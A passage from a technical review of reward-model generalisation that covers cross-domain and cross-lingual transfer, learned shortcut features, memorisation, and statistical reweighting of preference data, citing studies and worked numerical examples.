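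Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They are usually trained on steps labeled right or wrong rather than on comparisons, so they provide indirect evidence about preference data. But they are useful for testing transfer to other domains because most early ones were trained only on mathematics.

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. The paper compared majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, with a vote that weighted each solution by its reward model score. With the mathematics model Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, weighting added 4.8 points in mathematics, 2.9 in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

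Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model on all 14 subjects. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics model. They also trained two models on equally large samples of this new data, one with only mathematics questions and one with a random mix of subjects. The model trained on the mix did better in other subjects and slightly better in mathematics.

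This last experiment is among the clearest tests of topic composition, because the question format, the model that wrote the solutions, the model that labeled the steps and the amount of data were all the same. But Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that only about 75% of the solutions had correct labels.

Training on mathematics transfers well to code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one 72B process reward model on mathematics and another on code, and had each choose among several programs written by a language model. Across three language models and four coding tests, the mathematics model did better than the code model in eight of the 12 cases, tied in two and did worse in two. On LiveCodeBench, with programs from a 7B model, choosing with the mathematics model raised the success rate from 14.2% to 22.6%, while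 the code model raised it to 18.7%.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Zeng and colleagues' findings. Programs and proofs both require each step to follow strictly from the last, whereas the answer to a history question may depend on a single fact. Better labels may also have helped the mathematics model. Chen and colleagues kept only mathematics steps on which several language models agreed about where the error was, and describe no such filter for the code data.

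If the ability to judge logical connections between steps is what transfers to other domains, developers could train for it directly. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a model to judge whether a step fits with the steps before it, rather than whether it is correct in isolation. It reports consistent improvements outside mathematics, including for models trained on a single domain.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a multi-step task would succeed, then tested it separately on unfamiliar agent models and unfamiliar sets of tasks. Accuracy here is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On attempts by an agent model that was absent from training, accuracy was 0.795 after training on one other model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar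 sets of tasks, the predictor did no better than an untrained version, however much data it was trained on. More varied responses to the same tasks helped it judge new agent models but couldn't replace training on new tasks.

### Transfer between languages

Preference datasets in different languages usually also differ in culture, annotators and topics. Translating a single dataset can hold these fixed. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) translated Reddit comparisons from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the original votes as labels.

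Reward models trained on English preference data often work well in other languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that, on a multilingual version of RewardBench, reward models trained in English scored higher on average than models trained in the language of the test. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used the implicit scores of a model trained on English preferences to judge answers to prompts in other languages. On average, those scores agreed with GPT-4o more often than the scores of a reward model trained on multilingual Arena votes. Translating the answers into English before scoring them worked badly, possibly because translation distorted them.

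Even so, reward models tend to be less accurate outside English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested a range of them in 23 languages and found a significant gap between English and other languages. Accuracy was higher when the translations were better and for languages with more text available for training. Even when English comparisons are the best available training data for Thai, a reward model trained on them can still be less accurate in Thai than in English.

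A translated test also keeps the original labels. If Thai readers prefer a more formal answer than English readers, the English preference is still labeled as correct. High accuracy on translated pairs is therefore evidence that a reward model can process the language, but not that it can predict what speakers of that language prefer.

### Creative writing

Creative writing is harder to judge because it often has no factual errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested writing preferences on pairs from which it had tried to remove objective differences in quality. Ordinary reward models got 52.7% right, barely better than guessing, while generative reward models that reasoned before choosing got 81.8%. Larger models were not reliably better, and some 27B reward models did worse than 7B ones.

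The averages hide wide variation by genre, with individual models' accuracy ranging from 18.2% to 92%. An accuracy of 18.2% is far worse than guessing, so the model probably relied on a rule that contradicted readers' preferences in that genre. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the variation to genre-specific rules of thumb.

Training on comparisons from a domain helps reward models judge it. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences between stories, and these models judged held-out pairs better than general language models without such training. The best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored in the 70s, and smaller open ones scored between 56% and 60%. But when *LitBench* tested its approach on new fiction written by language models and judged by different people, the judges disagreed with the reward model's choice about 40% of the time.

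### What benchmark scores by domain can show

Developers often use a benchmark's category scores to see where a reward model is weak. These scores are useful for comparing models on the same pairs, as in the HelpSteer3 experiments. Comparing one model's scores across categories is much riskier, because the categories differ in more than topic.

Lin and colleagues' 2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 95.8% on the easy chat pairs of RewardBench, an older benchmark, and 46.6% on its hard chat pairs. Both categories are chat, so the 49-point difference must come largely from how the pairs were chosen and built. A five-point gap between chat and code could easily have the same cause.

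A reward model can also score well on a benchmark without judging the answers well. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct mathematics answers in RewardBench appeared inside a box, while the wrong ones followed the heading "Answer", so a reward model could do well by recognising the layout. RM-Bench avoids some of these problems in its chat category by starting with a good answer from GPT-4o and inserting errors, sometimes by changing a single word. People then checked both versions. The category is therefore a good test of whether a reward model notices mistakes in chat answers, but a poor test of whether it can tell a tactful answer from a rude one.

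Some domains are hard for reward models in general, so a low score in one of them doesn't necessarily show a failure to transfer. *GPRM* (2026) tested a process reward model with 4 billion parameters on a benchmark that includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 58% on GPQA and 71% on mathematics. The six other reward models in the comparison, with up to 340 billion parameters, scored between 53% and 59% on GPQA.

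A reward model can also fail seriously and still get a good overall score. Puri and Prakash's medical version preferred harmful advice in most of their test pairs, yet its score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%, which was still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based reward model's 77.9%. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3% to 85.3%, but 85.3% would not look alarming to someone who hadn't seen the earlier figure.

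A low score in one domain may reflect a difficult test or poor transfer. Le and colleagues distinguished the two by training a model on the target dataset itself and using it as a reference point. This requires many comparisons from the target dataset, and a developer may have none for a neglected domain.

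## Which learned features carry over, and which mislead?

A developer with no comparisons from a domain can still examine which features of an answer the reward model learned to reward in other domains. Accuracy matters in almost every domain, but a joke that improves a wedding speech could spoil a medical explanation. Other features, which researchers call shortcuts, predict preference only because of how the dataset was built.

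### Finding the features in a dataset

Because nobody can list in advance everything that might sway an annotator, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted the features from the data. They embedded both responses in each pair, subtracted one embedding from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder is a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few active features, about four out of 32.

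GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong, and a smaller model checked the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, including LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and the Reddit comparisons in SHP. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the audit covers only subjective requests. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF reward model evidently used much that the audit missed.

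### Features that people value almost everywhere

Answering the question directly and using structured formatting both predicted preference across the datasets. In Community Alignment, direct and practical suggestions raised an answer's predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, while writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Even so, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. The hard pairs in RM-Bench show that formatting can also mislead a reward model.

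Older votes from LMArena provide more evidence of broad preferences. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer the likely reasons behind 18,319 of these votes. They grouped the 4,469 different reasons into categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. These covered more than 89% of the reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

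To check these explanations, 50 people each looked at 20 pairs of answers, knowing which answer had won, and ticked the reasons they found convincing. They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, much more often than a random reason from the same topic, and chose "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. The same categories were useful within every topic, which suggests that a reward model doesn't need new features for each domain.

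This evidence is limited because GPT-4o and the human raters both knew the result of the original vote, so they may have given plausible reasons that had nothing to do with it. The instructions also asked GPT-4o for *stylistic* reasons, which may have made accuracy look less important than it was.

Reward models appear to learn such broad features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examined the features inside a reward model as it scored RM-Bench answers, which differed from the model's training data. One feature responded to calculation and programming and another to privacy and respect, and both were associated with the preferred answers. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such features are. Puri and Prakash's experiment, in which a preference for harmful medical advice spread to law and home safety, is stronger evidence that a reward model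 can apply one broad feature in many domains.

### Features whose value depends on the domain

The frequency of the 21 categories varied by topic. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humour and engagement almost never explained votes on computer science and AI, where accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness dominated. In the arts and humanities, humour and originality were much more common than usual, although accuracy and clarity still came up more often than humour. The meaning of a word could also vary by topic. For computer science, "concise" included short code as well as short explanations.

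GPT-4o could cite humour as a reason only if one answer was funnier than the other. Answers about code may rarely differ in that way, so these figures don't necessarily show that programmers dislike humour.

Movva and colleagues compared preferences for the same features across datasets. A language model marked which response showed more of each feature in 10,000 random examples per dataset, and some features turned out to help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in another:

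| Feature of the answer | Preferred in | Dispreferred in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal tone | Reddit, LMArena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing an unsafe request | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

The datasets differ in their annotators and responses as well as their topics, so topic alone may not explain the reversals. Even within a single topic, opposite features can both lower an answer's rating. PRISM's annotators marked answers down for asserting definite opinions on controversial subjects, but marked them down more for declining to give any opinion.

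The disagreement about refusals had a large effect on a trained reward model. In LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests. A 3B reward model trained on these votes got 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing gets 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its scores in other areas changed by no more than the margin of error.

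Only those labels changed, so this result is stronger evidence of causation than the correlations in the audit. It also shows that a developer can correct a preference without changing the dataset's mix of topics.

### Does a different prompt change the ranking?

A reward model has to weigh a feature like humour differently depending on the prompt, but ordinary training does little to ensure this. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so the model can often reduce its loss by learning which response looks better regardless of what the user asked.

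*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing 8B reward model by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with other prompts from the same dataset. The differences between the paired responses' scores stayed centred on their original values. This suggests that the model's preferences depend partly on the responses alone, but a random prompt may have nothing to do with either response, in which case there is no correct ranking.

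Mao and colleagues split the score into a part that depends on both the prompt and the response and a part that depends on the response alone:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

For a pair of responses, they define the prompt-free difference, Δr_free, as the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr_free) = 1/2

The average covers the prompts that could have produced the pair, with more weight on the likelier ones. Once the prompt-free difference is removed, neither response has an advantage on average.

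Suppose a reward model scores a long answer and a short answer about baking bread. The long answer leads by 3 on the half of likely prompts that ask how to bake a loaf, and by 1 on the half that ask only for the oven temperature. The prompt-free difference is 2, because subtracting 2 from each lead leaves +1 for the loaf prompts and −1 for the temperature prompts, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half. These remainders are the prompt-related differences. The temperature prompts shift the scores towards the short answer, but the long answer still leads by 1.

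Mao and colleagues used this split to reorder training. At each step, they updated the model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free difference and saved the others for later. They tested this on SHP comparisons chosen so that the longer reply was preferred 80% of the time. A 1B model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new order.

In another test, they added copies of the comparisons with the preference reversed and an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, so that the reversed choice made sense. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset reduced the RewardBench average from 52.0% to 46.4%, but training in the new order kept it at 51.6%. On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised an 8B model's score from 72% to 82%.

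The method assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every reward model. A large prompt-free difference also isn't always a fault. A garbled answer is worse than a readable one whatever the question, and broad features like clarity are useful partly because they depend little on the prompt.

Movva and colleagues also found that knowing the prompt barely helped a simple model predict annotators' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.717 with the responses alone to 0.726 when the model could weight the responses' features differently depending on the prompt. They suggest that a response often reveals what the user asked, for example by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. A reward model can therefore do well on existing data without using the prompt much.

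*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which every response is relevant to every prompt. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 requests covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The answers differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer was then given a new prompt, worded so that this answer would be the best of the four. For a request to define "armed robbery", one prompt asked for a precise legal definition, while another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

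A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the same answers the same way every time. It would get exactly half the pairs right, because each pair appears twice with a different answer correct each time, and it would pick the best of four answers 25% of the time. Across 24 reward models, the highest scores were 70.0% for pairs and 49.3% for picking the best of four. So the leading models adjust their rankings to the prompt, but not reliably.

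The best model on pairs scored 73.1% on chat, 73.2% on safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. All the reasoning answers had passed a correctness check, and Zhou and Li suggest that these answers differed less in style because proofs and code leave less room for variation. The low reasoning score is therefore not evidence that the model judges mathematics badly.

Each prompt also had two paraphrases. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A much larger 235B language model, asked to rank all four at once, was almost as accurate but gave identical rankings only 16% of the time.

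Language models wrote all the prompts and answers in RMGAP, and people inspected only a fifth of the requests. Real users might accept some of the rankings scored as wrong.

### What reward models memorize

Accuracy on a dataset doesn't show whether a reward model learned a general preference or remembered particular pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two with a measure called counterfactual memorization:

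memorization = (average probability given to the correct choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9 when trained on a pair and 0.4 when trained without it, memorization is 0.5. If both probabilities are 0.9, memorization is zero, because the model could predict the preference from other pairs.

Measuring this for every pair requires training the same model many times. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and another 25 on subsets of the English part of Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs). Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 models trained on its dataset. They held out all of a person's comparisons together, so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from other conversations.

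They then labeled the responses for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' own information about the people and responses. A small neural network predicted each pair's memorization from these features, and a standard attribution method estimated how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

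In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models never received the names of the 21 language models, but could recognize them by their writing styles. People preferred some language models to others, and the reward models learned similar rankings. On unseen pairs, the reward models were often wrong when people rejected a response from a usually popular model. They got more of these exceptions right on pairs in their training data, which means they had memorized them.

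This shortcut partly works, because better language models usually write better answers. But it doesn't help choose between two answers from the same model, and it could mislead when a new model writes in the style of an old, weak one.

All the responses in Community Alignment came from a single model, which rules out this shortcut. On this dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no important difference in these people's English or in the topics they discussed. But unlike the other participants, almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which was aimed at less educated people. Education and recruitment wave overlap too closely to separate their effects completely. Whichever caused the problem, a count of topics would not have revealed it.

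The models gained most from training on pairs in which one response was a clear favourite, but they were not much better at recognising such cases among unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this inefficient, since a model would ideally learn general rules from the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. Their training formula for PRISM put more weight on clear preferences, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula had no such weighting.

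On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, favouring longer, more complex responses and ones that did what the user asked. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs included some that broke the length rule because the preferred response was very short, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorize refusals that people preferred.

Reward models easily learn to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people tend to like more detailed answers, which need more words. The reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference also showed a bias toward length.

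These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and Verhoeven and colleagues trained a set of added parameters about 2% as large instead of the whole network. They trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy was highest after one. By the end, the models got 63% of held-out comparisons right in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. In a smaller experiment with a 3B model, memorization scores correlated strongly with those from the 1B models, and the ranking of features was nearly the same. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

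Their method also shows associations, not causes, and the estimates are noisy because there were only five models to test each unseen pair. The unseen pairs came from new people within the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what the models would do in a new domain, where they might depend on these rules even more.

### The contrast within each pair

A reward model can learn the wrong feature from a topic even when the dataset has thousands of comparisons on it. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 comparisons between stories, and the livelier story is also the longer one in 4,900 of them. Only the other 100 can show whether readers prefer lively stories or long ones. The topic's share of the dataset doesn't show how many comparisons separate liveliness from length.

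PRISM and Community Alignment show that what a reward model can learn about a topic depends on the responses people compare. Both projects asked people to talk to a chatbot about their values. Movva and colleagues found that the responses from PRISM's 21 models differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. On abortion, for example, one response might give information while the other declined to answer. A reward model can learn from such pairs that people prefer an informative response, but it learns much less about which information or viewpoint they want.

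For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. The responses were similar in style but differed in content. For example, one might recommend luxury options and another budget options.

This design avoided the model-identity shortcut but created another. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues doubt that hostility to the environment explains the gap. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with what people asked. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand clothes to be eco-friendly.

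A reward model could learn from these pairs to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who wants to reduce their household's emissions. Adding more fashion questions with the same kinds of responses would strengthen the association. Movva and colleagues' method can find such contrasts before anyone labels the pairs, because that step needs only the responses.

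## Can reweighting correct a skewed dataset?

A developer who can't collect new comparisons can still change how much each existing one counts. When too few young people answer a survey, pollsters routinely give each young person's answers more weight. Developers can do the same for underrepresented topics, either when they average a reward model's test results or when they train the model. Reweighting the test results is fairly safe, but the effects of reweighting the training data are much harder to predict.

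### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer sorts the comparisons into cells, such as domains, and gives every comparison in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the target / cell's share of the dataset

Suppose programming makes up 30% of a dataset but 4.2% of the prompts in the target. Each programming comparison gets a weight of 0.042 / 0.30 = 0.14, and every other comparison gets 0.958 / 0.70 = 1.37. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the 3,000 about programming then count as much as 420 unweighted ones. The two shares come from LMArena and ChatGPT and are only illustrative.

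The method requires overlap. For a domain with no comparisons, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can help.

The developer also has to know the target share of every cell. With 20 topics and 10 languages, there are 200 cells, one for each combination of topic and language, but statistics on chatbot use may give the shares of topics and languages only separately.

### Raking

When a dataset is reweighted on two variables, raking needs only the separate totals for each. It adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both fit. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan described the method in 1940.

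Suppose half of a dataset is about coding and 70% is in English, while the target has 20% coding and 60% English:

| | Coding, English | Coding, other languages | Other topics, English | Other topics, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 40.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| After matching topics | 16.0% | 4.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| After matching languages | 15.0% | 4.4% | 45.0% | 35.6% |
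| After several rounds | 15.4% | 4.6% | 44.6% | 35.4% |

The first step multiplies the coding cells by 0.4 and the others by 1.6. Coding then has the right share, but English does not, at 64%. Correcting the language shares moves coding slightly off target, to 19.4%, and a few more rounds remove the remaining error. Each cell's weight is its final share divided by its original share, so an English coding comparison gets a weight of 0.39.

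Raking preserves the dataset's own association between topic and language, which may differ from the target's. Suppose 12% of the target's prompts are non-English coding prompts and 8% are English coding prompts. The totals for topic and language could be the same as before, but raking would still give non-English coding prompts a share of only 4.6%. Sarig and colleagues therefore recommend using other weights, where possible, to draw conclusions about a subgroup.

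### Calibration and propensity weights

Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal showed in 1992 that post-stratification and raking are both cases of a more general method, calibration. The idea is to change the weights as little as possible while making the weighted totals match known ones:

minimise Σ (wᵢ − dᵢ)² / dᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = X

Here dᵢ is a comparison's starting weight, wᵢ is its new weight, xᵢ lists its features, and X contains the target totals. Replacing the squared difference with another measure of change gives raking.

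Calibration can also match averages, which don't divide the dataset into cells. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of prompts with 50, 100 and 150 words, so the average is 100, and the target average is 90. Weights of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 would match the target. Weights of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0 would too, but calibration uses the first set because those weights are closer to 1.

In another method, inverse propensity weighting, the developer trains a classifier to tell the dataset's prompts from a sample of target prompts. If the classifier estimates a probability p that a prompt came from the dataset, the prompt's weight is (1 − p) / p. A prompt with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 4.

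The classifier can use many features at once, but this makes the weights noisier. To limit the noise, Sarig and colleagues' software shrinks or drops features that do little to predict who is in the sample, and it trims extreme weights.

### Cells with few comparisons

Dividing a dataset into narrower topics soon leaves too little data in each. If a reward model gets two of five test comparisons about the programming language R right, its 40% accuracy is mostly noise.

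Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little introduced in 1997, pulls the estimates for small cells towards those for similar cells. In a simple version,

estimate = (n × cell's accuracy + k × average accuracy of similar cells) / (n + k)

where n is the number of comparisons in the cell, and k is larger when similar cells differ little from each other. Suppose average accuracy across programming languages is 80%, and individual languages vary around it with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Then k is about 20, and the estimate for R is (5 × 40 + 20 × 80) / 25 = 72%. If the cell had 500 comparisons and the same 40% accuracy, the estimate would be 41.5%.

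The post-stratification step then multiplies each cell's estimate by its target share and adds the results. A regression can estimate even a cell with no comparisons, but only from the data in other cells. If R users were such a cell, the estimate would miss any unusual preferences they had.

### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting makes results noisier because they depend more heavily on some comparisons than on others. Kish's formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, measures this cost:

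effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the programming example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 13,170. The effective sample size is therefore about 7,590, or 76% of the original 10,000.

The opposite correction, upweighting a rare topic, shrinks the effective sample much more. If programming makes up 4.2% of the dataset and 30% of the target, its 420 comparisons must account for 30% of the total weight. Each gets a weight of 7.14, while the others get 0.73. The squared weights add up to about 26,540, which leaves an effective sample of about 3,770 comparisons, or 38% of the dataset.

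Instead of weighting the comparisons, the developer could discard some of them. In the first case, the developer could keep all 7,000 comparisons on other subjects and 307 of those about programming. The total of 7,307 is almost as large as the effective sample size with weights. In the second case, the developer would have to cut the other subjects from 9,580 comparisons to 980, leaving only 1,400 in total.

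Trimming the weights preserves more of the effective sample but corrects less of the skew. If the developer caps the programming weight at 3 instead of 7.14, the effective sample rises from 38% to 77%, but programming then makes up only about 15% of the weighted data, half the target share.

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity the developer is measuring. It also accounts only for noise, so a large effective sample can still be biased.

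### Reweighting test results

Suppose a reward model gets 88% of programming comparisons and 70% of all others right. On a test where 30% of the comparisons are about programming, its accuracy is 75.4%. Reweighting the results to match a target with 4.2% programming gives 0.042 × 88 + 0.958 × 70, or 70.8%.

This use of weights is sound as long as every domain has enough comparisons and those comparisons are typical of the domain. Like the coverage formula, it doesn't depend on how the reward model works. With 1,000 test comparisons, the weighted accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 points for a test of the same size drawn from the target.

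A domain with few test comparisons causes more trouble when it makes up a large share of the target. If a domain makes up 30% of the target but has only ten test comparisons, and the model's accuracy there is about 70%, that domain alone gives the weighted average a margin of error of about 8.5 points. A developer should therefore report the number of comparisons and the accuracy in each domain alongside the weighted average. Readers with a different target can then apply their own weights.

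### Reweighting the training data

To use weights in training, a developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, use this weighted form of the Bradley-Terry loss:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × [−log σ(r(xᵢ, preferredᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ))] / Σ wᵢ

A comparison with a weight of 7.14 pushes the reward model's parameters 7.14 times as hard as it would with a weight of 1.

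An importance weight is the target probability q(x) of a kind of comparison x divided by its source probability p(x). In the average loss over the source, each kind of comparison contributes p(x) × loss. Multiplying by q(x) / p(x) turns this into q(x) × loss, which is its contribution to the average loss over the target. The weighted loss therefore estimates the average loss over the target, but minimising it doesn't always produce a better model.

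Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the benefit of reweighting depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and someone fits a straight line. The best line has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 for x between 1 and 2. No single line fits both ranges well, so the weights determine where the errors are larger. If they fit a parabola instead, the same curve is correct for every x, and unequal weights only make the estimate noisier.

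The same applies to the earlier example of a single length weight for two domains with conflicting length preferences. A model that can learn a separate rule for each domain doesn't have to fit one at the expense of the other. If one domain is rare, giving that domain's examples more weight may still help the model learn its rule when training time or data is limited.

### Why the effect can fade

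Large neural networks can fit almost any training set, which can make the weights on its examples irrelevant. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to classify photographs as cats or dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect.

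Byrd and Lipton then deliberately mislabeled 5% of the training images. The weights still made little difference, because the networks could memorize the wrong labels too.

Reward models use the same kind of logistic loss, which helps explain the fading. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by increasing the score differences. For a large difference m, the loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

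w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

The weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting log w from the score difference. For a weight of 7.14, this subtracts about 2, which matters a great deal when score differences are around 1 but hardly at all when they have grown to 100. Eventually the pairs with the smallest differences dominate the loss, whatever their weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical account of this process in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the theory to methods that keep changing the weights during training. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, they proved that, under certain conditions, weighted training produces nearly the same model as ordinary unweighted training (here called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM).

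When a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained with squared loss, each training step changes the parameters by a combination of the examples' input vectors. If none of these vectors is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters that training can reach fits all the examples. The weights on the examples therefore affect the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

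When Zhai and colleagues trained a model on six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters, even when a weak penalty discouraged large changes to them. A penalty 100 times as strong kept the parameters different, but the model no longer fitted the training data. Their proofs suggest that, in general, a penalty preserves the effect of the weights only if it noticeably worsens the fit.

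Several remedies avoid this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss did not undo the change. Removing an example also removes its constraint on the final model, which a low weight does not do.

Zhai and colleagues also describe replacing the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for a large score difference m. A weight of 7 then has the same effect as dividing the score difference by 7. This effect doesn't fade as the differences grow, although the supporting theory covers only linear classifiers.

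### Reward models trained for one pass

These results concern networks that train until they fit every example. Developers often train reward models for a single pass, and the 1B reward models in the memorization experiments were most accurate on unseen pairs after one pass. In a single pass, the model trains on each comparison only once, so it gets no further training on those it ranks wrongly. Its score differences also have less time to grow.

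Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, an early language model, supports this distinction. They trained it to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. The weights therefore probably still matter for reward models trained for one pass.

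Direct tests on reward models are recent and appear to be few. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a 0.5B reward model for one pass on 155,577 Arena votes. Its average loss on STEM comparisons was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both responses in each pair the same score. With weights learned from a separate set of STEM comparisons, the loss fell to 0.557. Weighting can therefore have a large effect in one pass, but this result doesn't show that weights based only on topic shares would do as well.

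Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested reweighting on a 9B reward model. They estimated how each of 74,508 comparisons affected the model's loss on RM-Bench, then chose weights for the comparisons to improve accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size after reweighting was roughly three-quarters of the original.

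The method also gave 5.3% of the comparisons negative weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the preferred and rejected responses in these comparisons, so weighting may not explain the whole effect. They also used RM-Bench to choose the weights and to measure the improvement.

The weights had very different effects across domains:

| RM-Bench domain | Change on easy pairs | Change on hard pairs |
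|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 points | +36.0 points |
| Code | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Mathematics | −11.4 points | +13.7 points |
| Safety, requests to refuse | −6.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Safety, requests to answer | −44.1 points | +14.2 points |

The largest drop was on requests that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of it to 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. These comparisons had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the overall gain on hard pairs.

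A simpler rule, weighting by length alone, did much worse. It overcorrected, making the model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, and it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by much more. Weights based on topic shares are also a simple rule and could have similar side effects. For example, reducing the weight of a chat domain might also remove most of the examples that teach a reward model not to favour refusals.

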